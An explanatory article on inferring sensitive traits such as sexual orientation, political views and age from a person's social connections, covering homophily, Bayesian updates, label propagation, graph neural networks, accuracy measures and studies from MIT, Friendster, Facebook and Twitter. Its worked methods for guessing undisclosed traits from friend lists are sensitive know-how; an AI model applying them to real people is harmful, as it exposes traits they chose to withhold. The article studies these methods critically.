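# Inferring Sensitive Traits from a Person's Social Connections

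## What does it mean to infer a trait from someone's connections?

Inferring a trait from social connections means estimating something about a person from information about the people they know. The trait may be one the person has never revealed, such as sexual orientation, political views, a health condition or the likelihood of repaying a loan. These traits are sensitive, meaning that exposing them can harm the person. Sociologists have observed since the 1920s that friends tend to resemble each other. Online social networks later gave researchers and the companies that run the networks the friend lists of millions of people. They can use these lists to guess an individual's traits from this resemblance.

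In 2007 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, tried to infer men's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends for a class project. Some men in the MIT network stated on their profiles that they were gay, while others did not give their orientation. The students' program estimated whether a man was gay from the share of his friends who identified themselves as gay. Marcus (2009), in *‘Too much information’*, reported that the students knew privately of some gay men who had not said so on the site, and that the program labelled all of them gay. A program that labelled every man gay would also have passed this check, and Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* pointed out that the students had no way of checking all their other predictions.

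Experiments like this one show what somebody with the data could do. Finding out whether companies, lenders or governments actually do it requires separate evidence. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, ran a larger test on 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. They found that such estimates were feasible, but said they had no evidence that companies keep "shadow profiles", files on people who never supplied the information.

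### Graphs and ties

Researchers represent a social network as a graph in which each person is a node and each tie between two people is an edge. A person's neighbours are the people directly tied to them. The Friendster data form a graph of 3.4 million nodes and about 11 million edges. Models often use friends of friends, who are two steps away, as well as neighbours. An edge can also have a direction, as when one Twitter account follows another, or a strength. Sarigol and colleagues gave a friend more weight when the two users had many friends in common.

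Ties include more than friendships on a website. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviews 327 studies, including work on call logs and text messages. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, used members' email contacts outside a network to predict which non-members knew each other, so the ties themselves can be guesses. Membership of the same group can stand in for a tie. Beigi and Liu (2018), in *Privacy in Social Media*, describe a method that picks out the groups most relevant to a trait and predicts the trait from who belongs to them. Kinship and payments between accounts are also ties, though people don't choose their relatives and may not think of a payment as social.

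### Disclosed, observed and inferred data

A man who writes on his profile that he is gay has disclosed the fact. A phone company's log of his calls is observed data, which accumulates as he uses the service. The program's estimate about his silent friend is inferred data, because it came from a model rather than from a person's disclosure or a device's record.

In *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes how aware people tend to be of each kind of data. Awareness is high for registrations and social network posts, medium or low for location sensors and camera images, and low for credit scores and estimates of disease risk. The OECD also treats "derived" data, which come from simple calculations such as a shopper's average purchase per visit, as a separate kind. The European Data Protection Board, which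 issues guidance on EU data protection law, distinguishes three kinds of data in the consultation draft of its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020). It warns that inferring characteristics a person had not actively disclosed weakens that person's control over their data.

These schemes fit inference from friends rather awkwardly. *Questions about the guidelines on the targeting of social media users*, a reply to the Board's consultation, reproduces the draft's definition of inferred data as data that a company creates "on the basis of the data provided by the data subject" (the person the data describe). But in the MIT case, the silent man's friends provided the revealing data. The OECD comes closer when it notes that people may share information about themselves "or others", as they do with a friend list, where every entry describes two people.

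### Why connected people resemble each other

Inferring a trait from someone's connections would not work if people made friends at random. In *Birds of a Feather*, the standard review of the sociological research, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) define homophily as the principle that contact is more frequent between similar people than between dissimilar people. They find it in marriage, friendship, work relationships and acquaintance, and it tends to be stronger where two people have several kinds of tie. In the United States, race and ethnicity divide networks most sharply. In one national sample, only 8% of adults who named two or more confidants mentioned someone of another race, less than a seventh of the racial mixing that random choice would produce.

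The comparison with random choice matters because friends share some traits by chance. If 90% of a population has a trait, most pairs of friends will share it even if friendships are random. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, and call the excess over it inbreeding homophily. Only the excess helps to infer a particular person's trait. In the Friendster data, Sarigol and colleagues sorted users into eight classes by gender and stated romantic interest. About 30% of friendships joined two users of the same class, compared with about 21% expected if friendships were random (the sum of the squared class shares). The excess is about nine percentage points, and more than half of all users belonged to the two classes that had stated no interest. The excess can be much larger for particular groups. FlowingData, a statistics blog, summarized the MIT result as gay men having around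 seven times more gay friends than straight men.

The reason friends are alike is harder to establish. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might say yes because Joey's example inspired him (influence), because they became friends through a shared love of jumping off bridges (choice of friends), or because they are both on a collapsing bridge and jumping is safer (shared surroundings). Shalizi and Thomas use "homophily" only for the choice of friends. McPherson and colleagues use it for the whole pattern of resemblance, whatever its cause, and prediction depends on that whole pattern.

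All three causes operate, though probably not equally. Studies that followed teenagers in the 1970s found that friends were alike in school achievement and marijuana use more because they had picked similar friends than because they had changed each other. McPherson and colleagues think the same holds for political views. But neighbourhoods, families, schools and workplaces have already sorted the people they pick from. One study found that 88% of third graders' friendships were with children in their own grade. The causes are also easy to mistake for one another. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of Pat and Lee, who become friends because both were recently injured, and who both gain weight because of their injuries. To an outsider, it would look as if weight gain had spread from one to the other.

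Shalizi and Thomas argue that observation alone generally cannot separate influence from friend choice when the traits behind the choice are not recorded. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his hidden traits, which are a clue to Ian's because the two are friends. Ian's traits affect what he does next, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's later behaviour whether or not Joey has any effect on him. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people with a hidden score between 0 and 1 that drove their behaviour. Potential friendships were more likely between people with similar scores, with a probability of one half for identical scores and about 5% for the most different pair. Nobody influenced anybody, yet a person's behaviour could still be predicted from their friends' earlier behaviour. According to *Homophily-adjusted social influence estimation* (2024), separating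 the causes still takes strong assumptions when the data come from a single point in time.

Not knowing why neighbours in a network are alike is a serious obstacle to changing their behaviour. Restraining Joey will help keep Ian off the bridge only if Joey's example influences Ian. Prediction requires only the correlation between neighbours, whatever its cause. But a model built this way includes nothing that would flag a group or period in which the correlation is weaker.

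### How to read an accuracy figure

A real correlation can still lead to poor guesses about individuals. Much depends on the base rate, the share of the whole population that has the trait. According to FlowingData, the MIT students' model classed 17% of gay men in the test data as straight and 22% of straight men as gay. If those rates held for 10,000 men, 5% of them gay (a round figure for illustration), the model would class 2,505 men as gay, but only 415 of them, about one in six, would be.

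| | Model says gay | Model says straight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay men | 415 | 85 | 500 |
| Straight men | 2,090 | 7,410 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,505 | 7,495 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of people with the trait whom the model flags, here 415 of 500, or 83%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, here 415 of 2,505, or about 17%, so about five out of every six flagged men are straight. A flagged man is still more than three times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random. If half of the men were gay, the same error rates would give a precision of 79%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to recall and precision. The model classifies about 78% of the men in the table correctly, while a rule that labeled everyone straight would classify 95% correctly and identify none of the gay men.

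Raising precision often lowers recall, because a model that flags only the clearest cases wrongly flags fewer people but misses more who have the trait. In an extreme case from Sarigol and colleagues, homosexual women made up about 2% of users, and precision for this class rose as high as 60% while recall stayed between 2% and 4%. A flagged user could therefore be far more likely than average to belong to the class, but the model missed so many of its members that not being flagged was almost no evidence of being outside it.

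Many studies report a different measure, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random person with the trait above a random person without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we draw one gay man and one straight man from the table, the model labels both correctly with probability 0.83 × 0.78, or 0.647. It gives both the same label with probability 0.315, and a coin toss would put half of those pairs in the right order, which adds 0.158. The AUC is therefore 0.805. Hinds and Joinson report an AUC of around 0.80 for the studies that inferred sexual orientation from other people's data. The calculation doesn't use the base rate, so the AUC is the same whether precision is 17% or 79%. An AUC of 0.80 means that a model ranks people fairly well, but a flagged person can't tell from it how likely the flag is to be right.

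### Evidence that other people supplied

Models can also infer traits from what a person does. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013) predicted sexual orientation, religious and political views and the use of addictive substances from the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. *From Beats to Breaches* (2026) uses a person's music playlists as evidence. The "personal knowledge graph" in *GraphProfiler* (2026) is different from a social graph, since it links facts drawn from one user's own traces rather than people who know each other.

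Beigi and Liu treat friend-based and behaviour-based inference as separate families, with a third that combines them. A person's connections can reveal as much as their own data. Hinds and Joinson describe a study of Twitter users that predicted gender with 80.02% accuracy from the accounts a person was connected to, and 79.50% from the person's own account. But gender is easy to predict, and there is much less evidence on sensitive traits. Of the 327 studies in Hinds and Joinson's review, 241 covered gender, nine covered health and seven covered sexual orientation.

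The two kinds of inference differ most in who can withhold the evidence. A user who worries about Likes can stop clicking, but the estimate about the silent man at MIT relied on what his friends had written about themselves. He could have hidden his friend list, as a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recommended to Marcus. But the students belonged to the same MIT network and could see the lists anyway, and a friendship also appears on the other person's list. Beigi and Liu describe researchers who estimated the ages of Facebook users from the ages of their friends. When a user's own list was unavailable, the researchers rebuilt part of it by finding that user in other people's lists.

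## How does a model turn friends' traits into a guess about one person?

Once a program has a person's friend list, or has rebuilt it from other people's lists, it needs a rule for turning that list into a score. Some people in the graph have disclosed whether they have the trait. Researchers call these people labelled, and the model scores everyone else. The simplest rules use only a person's direct neighbours. More elaborate ones also use more distant people in the graph, or use the labelled people to learn which ties to weight most heavily.

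### Counting friends

The simplest rule is a vote, in which the program scores a person by the share of their labelled friends (those whose trait is already recorded) who have the trait. Someone with ten labelled friends, two of whom have it, scores 0.2. If none of the person's friends are labelled, the program uses the share among all labelled people. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, tested this rule on students' gender and cited a version of it from 2007. Researchers now use it mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

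A score of 0.2 is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of all people who have the trait. If the trait is being a woman, two women among ten friends may hint that the person is a man. But if only 3% of people have the trait, two in ten is nearly seven times the share expected by chance. A strict majority rule ignores the base rate. It would almost never flag anybody for a rare trait, because even people with the trait seldom have a majority of friends who share it.

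### Weighing each friend as evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, accounts for the base rate. Suppose 3% of people have some trait. Among the friends of people who have it, 20% have it too, compared with 3% of everyone else's friends. These figures are invented, but a program could estimate real ones by counting among labelled people. Now consider a woman who has never mentioned the trait. Of her ten friends, two have disclosed that they have it and eight that they do not.

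The sum is easiest in odds, the probability of having the trait divided by the probability of not having it. Before anyone looks at her friends, her odds are 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. A friend with the trait is 0.20/0.03, or 6.7, times as likely to appear on her list if she has it as if she does not. A friend without the trait is 0.80/0.97, or 0.82, times as likely. Multiplying the ten factors gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the whole list fits a person with the trait than a person without it:

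$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.03}\right)^{2}\times\left(\frac{0.80}{0.97}\right)^{8}\approx 44.4\times 0.214\approx 9.5$$

Her new odds are 0.031 × 9.5, or about 0.29, which is a probability of about 23%. That is more than seven times the base rate, but a guess that she has the trait would still be wrong more often than right.

The estimate is very sensitive to each friend's trait. Changing one friend from not having the trait to having it multiplies the odds that the person has it by about eight.

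| Friends with the trait, out of ten | Estimate for the person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 70% |

If one of a person's ten friends has the trait, the estimate barely moves from the base rate, because the nine without it cancel the effect. If three have it, the model estimates that the person more likely than not has it too.

The eight friends without the trait lower the estimate only because they said they don't have it. If they had said nothing, and silence carried no information, their factors would drop out of the calculation, giving a likelihood ratio of 44.4 and an estimate of 58%. A program that counts silent friends as friends without the trait can therefore produce an estimate of 23% when the list supports 58%. In practice, silence usually carries some information, and the size of the correction is hard to know.

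### Friends who know each other

Multiplying the factors assumes that each friend is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the two friends with the trait are a couple whom the woman met on the same evening. Once one of them is on her list, the other is almost certain to be there too and adds little evidence. If the program counts the couple once, the likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to 1.4 and the estimate falls from 23% to 4%, close to the starting estimate.

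Overlap among the eight friends without the trait would have the opposite effect, because the program would overcount the evidence against the trait. In general, the multiplication makes the result too extreme. If all ten friends belong to one circle and together provide half as much information as ten people who don't know each other, the right likelihood ratio is the square root of 9.5, about 3.1, and the estimate is 9%.

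Such overlap is common in real friend lists because people meet their friends' friends. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (2020) models this process, called triadic closure, alongside people's preference for others like themselves. In the model, closure amplifies the homophily that preference alone would produce. Some of the resemblance a program finds between neighbours therefore comes from people who met through one another, and treating each of them as independent evidence gives too much weight to friends who came through the same introduction.

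### Letting guesses spread through the graph

A vote or a Bayesian update has no evidence to use when none of a person's friends is labelled, which is common where few people disclose the trait. Label propagation handles this by also using the estimated scores of unlabelled friends. Labelled people keep a fixed score of 1 if they have the trait and 0 if they don't. Everyone else starts at 0.5, and the model repeatedly replaces each of their scores with the average of their friends' scores until the scores stop changing.

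In a chain of four people, Ana is friends with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Dev. Ana has disclosed that she has the trait, so her score is 1, and Dev has disclosed that he does not, so his is 0. Ben and Cara have disclosed nothing and start at 0.5. In each round, the model replaces Ben's and Cara's scores with the average of their friends' scores from the previous round. Ben moves to 0.75 and then 0.625, Cara moves to 0.25 and then 0.375, and they settle at two thirds and one third. A plain vote would have given Cara zero, because her only labelled friend is Dev. Ben's final score is also the chance that a walker who starts at Ben and moves to a random friend at each step reaches Ana before Dev. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty published a method of this kind in 2003.

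Fu, Xie and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Social Status via Social Networks*, applied the idea to 3.4 million users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. They wanted to rank universities, occupations and regions by the standing of their members, and for that they first had to guess who belonged to which. Only 10,256 users had a known university. Their update gives some friends more say than others:

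$$\hat{Q}_u=\frac{\sum_{v} f(u,v)\,Q_v}{\sum_{v} f(u,v)}$$

Here $Q_v$ is the score of friend $v$, $\hat{Q}_u$ is the new score of person $u$, and $f(u,v)$ is the strength of the tie from $u$ to $v$. The sums run over $u$'s friends, the users who follow $u$ and whom $u$ follows back. The program calculates the strength from eleven features, such as the number of friends the two have in common. To set each feature's weight, it hides the known labels of some users and adjusts the weights until propagation recovers those labels as closely as possible. The whole process took less than an hour on a single server.

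How well propagation can work depends on the trait. Fu and colleagues found that two users who followed each other had the same university 13.5% of the time, compared with 1.8% for unconnected pairs. The relative difference was much smaller for broad occupational groups, at 48.3% and 28.7%. The labelled users had verified accounts and tended to be popular and influential, so ties among them may not be typical of the other users the program labelled.

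### Why friends of friends can give away more than friends

Voting and propagation both assume that neighbours are alike, but for some traits they hardly are. According to Stanford News (2018), a person's online friends generally reflect their age, race or political views, while gender had seemed easier to hide. Altenburger and Ugander found a way to infer it anyway, using a pattern they named monophily, or "love of one", which they describe in *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends* (2018).

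In a hypothetical college with equal numbers of men and women, half the students have friends who are 80% women, and the other half have friends who are 20% women. A student's own gender has no bearing on which half they belong to. Overall, friendships show no preference for either gender, so knowing that Frank is a man doesn't help us guess the gender of his friend Tess. But if most of Frank's other friends are women, he probably belongs to the first half, so Tess is probably a woman. In this college, two people who share a friend have the same gender 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50% for two people who are friends.

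Altenburger and Ugander studied Facebook friendships from September 2005 at 97 American colleges. At Amherst College, 55% of women's friendships were with women and 51% of men's were with men, which is close to random mixing. Individual students varied around those averages more than chance would explain, and the estimated standard deviation of this extra variation at Amherst was about ten percentage points. All 97 colleges showed extra variation of this kind. With a standard deviation of ten points, two friends of the same student match in gender only about 52% of the time. One friend of a friend is therefore a weak clue to a student's gender, but the method works because people have so many of them.

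The researchers kept some students' genders as labels and had each method guess the rest. Across the colleges, a vote among friends of friends did considerably better than a vote among friends. The researchers then generated artificial networks where they could switch each pattern on and off. Every method predicted well with homophily alone. When only monophily was present, the methods that used friends of friends still worked, but propagation and voting among friends did no better than chance.

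The strongest of these at Amherst was LINK, from 2009. LINK gives each person a row of yes-or-no entries showing whether they are friends with each other person in the network. It then fits a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted clues and converts the total into a probability. If Frank's labelled friends are mostly women, being friends with Frank gets a positive weight for "woman", regardless of Frank's own gender, and Tess's score rises.

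The college study shows that weak resemblance between friends doesn't guarantee privacy. But it looked at gender, which is seldom a secret, so it can't establish whether health conditions or sexual orientation show enough monophily to matter.

### Adding what people do

A graph of friendships can also include behaviour. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, built a network with three kinds of node: users, things users do (such as reviewing a particular app) and attribute values (such as a city or an employer). An edge joins a user to each app they reviewed and to each attribute they made public. Two strangers who reviewed the same app are two steps apart. A group could be added as another node, joined to all its members.

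To guess a target's trait, the method gives the target a fixed number of votes. In each round, every user who holds votes returns part of them to the target and divides the rest among their friends and people who share a behaviour or an attribute with them. Returning votes keeps most of them among people close to the target in the graph. After the last round, each user splits their votes evenly among their public attribute values, so a user with 12 votes and three listed cities gives four to each city. The value with the most votes is the guess.

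In a test on 1.1 million Google+ users and their Google Play reviews, the method correctly inferred, for 57% of users, a city where they had lived. When it was limited to the half of users with the most confident predictions, the figure rose above 90%. Its precision was more than 20% higher than that of methods using only friends and around 100% higher than that of methods using only behaviour, so friends were the better clue in this data. When Gong and Liu joined the friend and behaviour features into one list, the results got worse. The attributes they tested (city, employer and field of study) suit the method because colleagues and classmates befriend one another and some apps are popular only in certain cities, so the 57% figure is a poor guide to how well it would infer health or sexuality.

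### Message passing

Graph neural networks (GNNs), which became common from about 2017, replace these hand-made rules with one general step that the model learns from data. Every person starts with a list of numbers that describes them, such as their age, activity and any disclosed trait. In one round of message passing, each person's list is combined with the lists of their neighbours:

$$h_v^{\text{new}}=\sigma\Big(W h_v+U\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u\Big)$$

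Here $h_v$ is person $v$'s list of numbers and $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, the same for everybody, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that lets the model represent more than straight-line relationships. Many models take the mean of the neighbours' lists instead of the sum. After the last round, a final formula turns each person's list into a probability. Training adjusts $W$ and $U$ until the probabilities for labelled people match their labels.

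One round of message passing can reproduce both older methods. Suppose $U$ adds 1.90 for each friend with the trait and subtracts 0.193 for each friend without it, $W$ supplies a starting value of −3.48, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts a total into a probability. For the woman with ten friends, the total is −3.48 + 2 × 1.90 − 8 × 0.193, or about −1.22, which the logistic function converts to 23%. This matches the Bayesian update exactly because the weights are the natural logarithms of the Bayesian factors. With a mean in place of the sum and simpler weights, message passing reproduces the neighbour vote.

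A GNN learns those weights, so nobody has to choose them by hand, and it can also use information from beyond a person's immediate friends. In a second round, the friends' lists contain information about their own friends, so the model can pick up monophily if it is present in the training data. Some newer versions calculate a separate weight for each neighbour from both people's numbers. Fu and colleagues did much the same with their eleven features, but these models learn their own features. Some use different weights for different kinds of tie, which suits data that mix relatives, colleagues and payments. Others pass messages directly between people who are far apart in the network.

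Friends who know each other remain a problem for GNNs. For example, six people might form two separate trios of mutual friends, while six others form a single ring in which each person is friends with the person on either side. Everyone has exactly two friends, so if all twelve start with the same numbers, the formula above gives them all the same result however many rounds it runs, even though a person's two friends know each other only in the trios. Designers can distinguish the two cases by adding features such as a count of common friends. A GNN's flexibility also has a drawback, since a trained model can leak facts about the people and ties it learned from.

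### Age estimation on social platforms

None of these studies shows that companies estimate people's traits from their friends. The clearest evidence that some do comes from age checks. Age is not sensitive in the way health is, but people often misstate it online, and platforms now have legal reasons to estimate it.

Since 10 December 2025, people under 16 in Australia may not hold accounts on certain social media services. Snap's *Australia Privacy Notice* (2025) took effect the same day. According to Naidu (2025), in *Snapchat adds minimum age requirements in Australia*, Snap determines a user's country and age from data that includes date of birth, behaviour on the app, conversations with its chatbot and "information about friends on the platform". Snap may also send a user for a further check to an outside company, k-ID, which tells Snap only whether the user is above 16.

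Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has described a similar system. It looks at the ages in birthday messages from other people, such as "Happy 21st Bday!" (Meta, *How Do We Know Someone Is Old Enough to Use Our Apps?*, 2021). Meta (2022) added that it trained a classifier to separate adults from teenagers using signals that included "interactions with other profiles and content". Staff labelled birthday posts by hand, with identifying details removed, and Meta tested the classifier against those labels country by country. It also checked how the classifier performed for new users, who have had little time to interact with anything.

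The evidence that Meta uses friend lists to estimate age is second-hand. *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists "who their friends are" among the clues to users' ages on Instagram. Meta's own *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes estimates drawn from activity, text and photos. It does not mention friends or give the weight of any signal. Meta reports that it has moved millions of accounts into teenage settings in the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, including accounts that listed an adult birthday. In 2026 it extended the system on Instagram to the 27 EU countries and Brazil.

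The August 2026 settlement between Meta and American state attorneys general makes the use of ties more explicit. Ortutay reports that when Meta removes a user for being under 13, it will also check the ages of that user's friends. This applies the logic of the neighbour vote to enforcement.

The settlement also limits errors, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. In the first year, Meta's own methods may misclassify as adults no more than 7% of users aged 13 to 15 and no more than 14% of those aged 16 and 17. These limits fall to 5% and 10% in the second year. If the system wrongly places someone under 13, Meta deactivates the account and will delete it unless the owner proves their age.

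## How well do friendships reveal sexual orientation and political views?

Identity documents such as passports record age, but they don't record sexual orientation and seldom record political views. Nearly all researchers who infer these two traits therefore check their guesses against what people wrote on their own profiles, which they call ground truth. Their accuracy figures measure agreement with those profiles. Most of the figures are also more than a decade old and come from services that have since closed or changed.

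Hinds and Joinson found only seven studies on inferring sexual orientation up to October 2018, compared with 33 on political orientation. Two of the seven used Facebook Likes, one used the places where Weibo users checked in, and one used photographs from a dating site. The other three used a person's connections: the MIT project, the Friendster study by Sarigol and colleagues, and a separate Friendster paper by Garcia, who also worked on the Sarigol study. All the review's evidence on friendship and sexual orientation therefore comes from one class project and one defunct social network.

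### The MIT project

Jernigan and Mistree began their project in 2007 and published it in *First Monday* (vol. 14, no. 10) in October 2009. They collected 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network. According to ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook* (2009), 1,544 of the men identified as straight, 21 as bisexual and 33 as gay. The students took these labels from the profile field "interested in", according to the blog post *Using data from the social network Facebook* (2009). That field lists men, women or both, rather than orientation itself.

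The students then compared friend lists. Marcus reported that the share of openly gay men among a gay man's friends was between 3 and 18.3 times the share among a straight man's friends. They used logistic regression to turn this share into a probability that a man was gay.

The model's 83% recall is an imprecise estimate because the sample included only 33 gay men. Even if the students tested the model on all 33, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 92%.

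The students also ran the program on 947 men who had not given their orientation. A private check of the results covered only ten of these men, all of them gay, and the program got all ten right. A program that identifies 75% of gay men would still do this about 6% of the time, and one that identifies 83% would do it about 16% of the time. The ten men's classmates already knew they were gay, so these men may have had more openly gay friends than men who had told nobody. Because the check included no straight men, it could not reveal false positives. At the error rate in the test data, the model would have labelled about 200 straight men among the 947 as gay. Hal Abelson, who taught the class, told ABC News that the students could not meet rigorous scientific standards within the limits of a class project.

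The method was less successful at identifying lesbian women and bisexual people of either sex. Neither press account gives a reason. The sample may have had too few openly lesbian students for a model to learn a pattern, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same weakness appeared on Friendster, where the researchers had about 20,000 lesbian women to study.

*An exploration of fetish social networks and communities* (2015) also reports a link between gay men's friendships and their orientation. On a fetish site, gay men's friend lists were 32% gay men on average, although gay men made up 1.5% of users. That ratio, about 21 to 1, is higher than any in the MIT data. But many people on such a site are looking for partners, so a "friend" there may be someone they are attracted to. The study also did not use this figure to predict anyone's orientation.

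### The Friendster experiment

Sarigol and colleagues had more than 800 times as many profiles as the MIT students, and they designed their test so that they could check every guess. They wanted to know how well a service could build a "partial shadow profile", meaning an estimate of something its own users had chosen to withhold. (They tested predictions about people with no account separately.)

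The researchers started with 1,027,400 users who had stated a romantic interest in at least one gender, and sorted them into six classes by gender and orientation. To simulate non-disclosure, they randomly split the users into a disclosing group and a non-disclosing group, varying the share who disclosed from 10% to 90%. For the non-disclosing group, they hid orientation and other details such as age and gender, but kept the friendships. They trained a model on the disclosing group and used it to predict the classes of the other users. They repeated the process ten times at each level of disclosure.

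The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each based on a series of numerical tests. The tests used the number and average age of the people up to three steps away from the user, and how many of them belonged to each gender, relationship status and orientation. The data contained only about three ties for every person.

To measure how far the guesses beat chance, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

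$$\kappa=\frac{p_a-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of cases the model guesses correctly, and $p_e$ is the share it would get right by luck. If a model is right 80% of the time and luck alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means every guess is correct. The privacy leak factor for each class is the slope of a straight line fitted to kappa as disclosure rose. A slope of 0.24 means that kappa would rise by 0.024 for every additional 10% of users who disclosed.

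| Class | Share of people tested | Privacy leak factor |
|---|---|---|
| Straight men | 47% | 0.02 |
| Straight women | 23% | 0.04 |
| Bisexual women | 16% | 0.06 |
| Bisexual men | 9% | 0.09 |
| Gay men | 4% | 0.24 |
| Lesbian women | 2% | 0.02 |

Gay men who did not disclose their orientation lost the most privacy when other people disclosed theirs. Kappa, which measures how well predictions match the truth beyond chance, rose 12 times as steeply with disclosure for gay men as for straight men. The model predicted gay men poorly when only 10% of users disclosed, but raising that share to 90% would add about 0.19 to kappa. The slope for bisexual women was not statistically reliable. The slope shows how much predictions improve with disclosure, not how accurate they are, so a class can have a flat slope whether its predictions are good or bad throughout.

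Predictions for lesbian women were poor throughout, with precision rising to 60% but recall never exceeding 4%. In a group of 100,000 people with the same mix, about 2,000 would be lesbian women. At those rates, the model would label about 133 people as lesbian, be right about 80 of them, and miss the other 1,920 lesbian women.

Some of the difference between lesbian women and gay men may come from how the model chose its answers. A random forest that must pick one of six classes will rarely pick one that covers 2% of people unless the evidence is very strong. The model also had to infer each silent user's gender, not only their orientation. The classes were less distinct for women, too. Eight times as many women stated an interest in both genders as in women alone, while about twice as many men stated an interest in both genders as in men alone. None of this rules out the simpler explanation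 that lesbian women's friendships on Friendster resembled other people's more than gay men's did.

The choice of a single best class also explains why the MIT and Friendster results look so different. The MIT model identified 83% of gay men but also wrongly labeled many others as gay, while the Friendster model identified few lesbian women and was usually right about those it flagged. This is the usual trade-off between recall and precision, so the two results don't show that friendships were more revealing on Facebook.

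The ground-truth labels for sexual orientation may also be inaccurate. A quarter of the people tested counted as bisexual, far more than population surveys usually find. Some users may have ticked every box on a form about dating without meaning to describe their orientation.

Because accuracy varied little across the ten repetitions, Sarigol and colleagues concluded that it hardly matters which users disclose once about 30% do. That holds for their simulation, in which the users who did not disclose were selected at random, but real people who hide their orientation may differ from those who state it.

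### Political views among college friends

Political views should be easier to infer, since friends tend to share them. Zheleva and Getoor (2009), in *To Join or Not to Join*, tested this on the Facebook profiles of all 1,598 first-year students at a small American college. Political views were stated on 965 of the profiles: 545 were liberal or very liberal, 210 moderate, 114 conservative or very conservative, and the rest libertarian, apathetic or "other". The researchers hid the answers of half the students and tried to infer them.

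Guessing "liberal" for everyone was right 56.5% of the time, so a method had to beat that to be useful. Zheleva and Getoor tried a vote among a student's friends, and a repeated vote that also counted guesses about friends who had not disclosed their views. They also introduced LINK, the method that learns which particular friends are informative. The dataset did not record groups, so they treated students who shared a favourite book, film or musician as members of the same group. They ran the same tests on gender.

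| Method | Gender | Political views |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Vote among friends | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Repeated vote | 50.4% | 56.3% |
| LINK | 68.6% | 58.1% |
| Favourite books, films and music | 73.4% | 45.2% |
| LINK and favourites together | 72.5% | 57.8% |

None of the methods predicted political views significantly better than the constant guess. When Zheleva and Getoor simplified the question to whether a student was liberal, LINK did best with 61.8%, which they still considered similar to the constant guess. Predictions based on favourites did worse than the constant guess. They suggested that first-year students' tastes may have little to do with their politics, and that people who like the same film are not really a social group.

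The vote failed because friendships were only weakly related to political views. About 40.3% of ties joined two students with the same political label, compared with about 38.4% expected from the number of students with each label if friendships had formed at random. A difference of two percentage points is almost useless to a model. The average student was friends with 70 of the 965 students who had stated a view, or about 7%, so a friend list was close to a random sample of the class. First-year students who have just arrived at a small college probably befriend whoever is nearby.

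This result reverses the usual expectation that friends reveal politics and conceal gender. LINK predicted gender even though the vote among friends was useless, which fits the pattern of monophily that Altenburger and Ugander later described. Politics showed neither pattern. But the data come from one college with nearly five liberals for every conservative, so they can't establish that friendships reveal little about politics among adults who have had years to choose their friends.

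Groups that people join can be much more informative than friendships. Zheleva and Getoor also predicted the home countries of 9,179 users of Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Always guessing the most common country was right 27.7% of the time and a vote among friends 28.4%, but a model that used group memberships reached 63.5%. When they kept only the groups whose members mostly came from one country, they could make predictions for about half of the users whose countries were hidden, with 83.6% accuracy. The useful groups weren't always obvious. One, called "::PONX::", was named after a Mexican magazine and helped show that a user who claimed to be from all over the world was probably from Mexico.

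Some evidence suggests that this extends to politics. In 2007 Murat Kantarcioglu of the University of Texas at Dallas and a student collected more than 167,000 Facebook profiles from the Dallas and Fort Worth area to predict political affiliation. ABC News reported that they found group memberships and favourite films more predictive than some other kinds of information. People choose a political group or a film for its subject, but they may befriend a roommate regardless of how either of them votes.

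### Political views on Twitter

Unlike a college friendship, following an account on Twitter doesn't require the other person's agreement, and people often follow strangers because of what they post. Al Zamal, Liu and Ruths (2012), in *Homophily and Latent Attribute Inference*, tested whether these ties reveal a user's politics, age and gender. Their method used the profiles and tweets of a user's friends, including the words and hashtags they used often, and did not need to know which party those friends supported. A user who never mentioned politics could therefore be classified as a Republican because of the hashtags their friends used.

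The researchers compared a model that used only a person's own account with one that also used their neighbours' accounts. Adding the neighbours significantly improved predictions of age and political affiliation. A model that used only the neighbours did better than one that used only the person's own account. The best choice of neighbours also depended on the trait, so an analyst guessing someone's politics may need to look at different people from one guessing their age.

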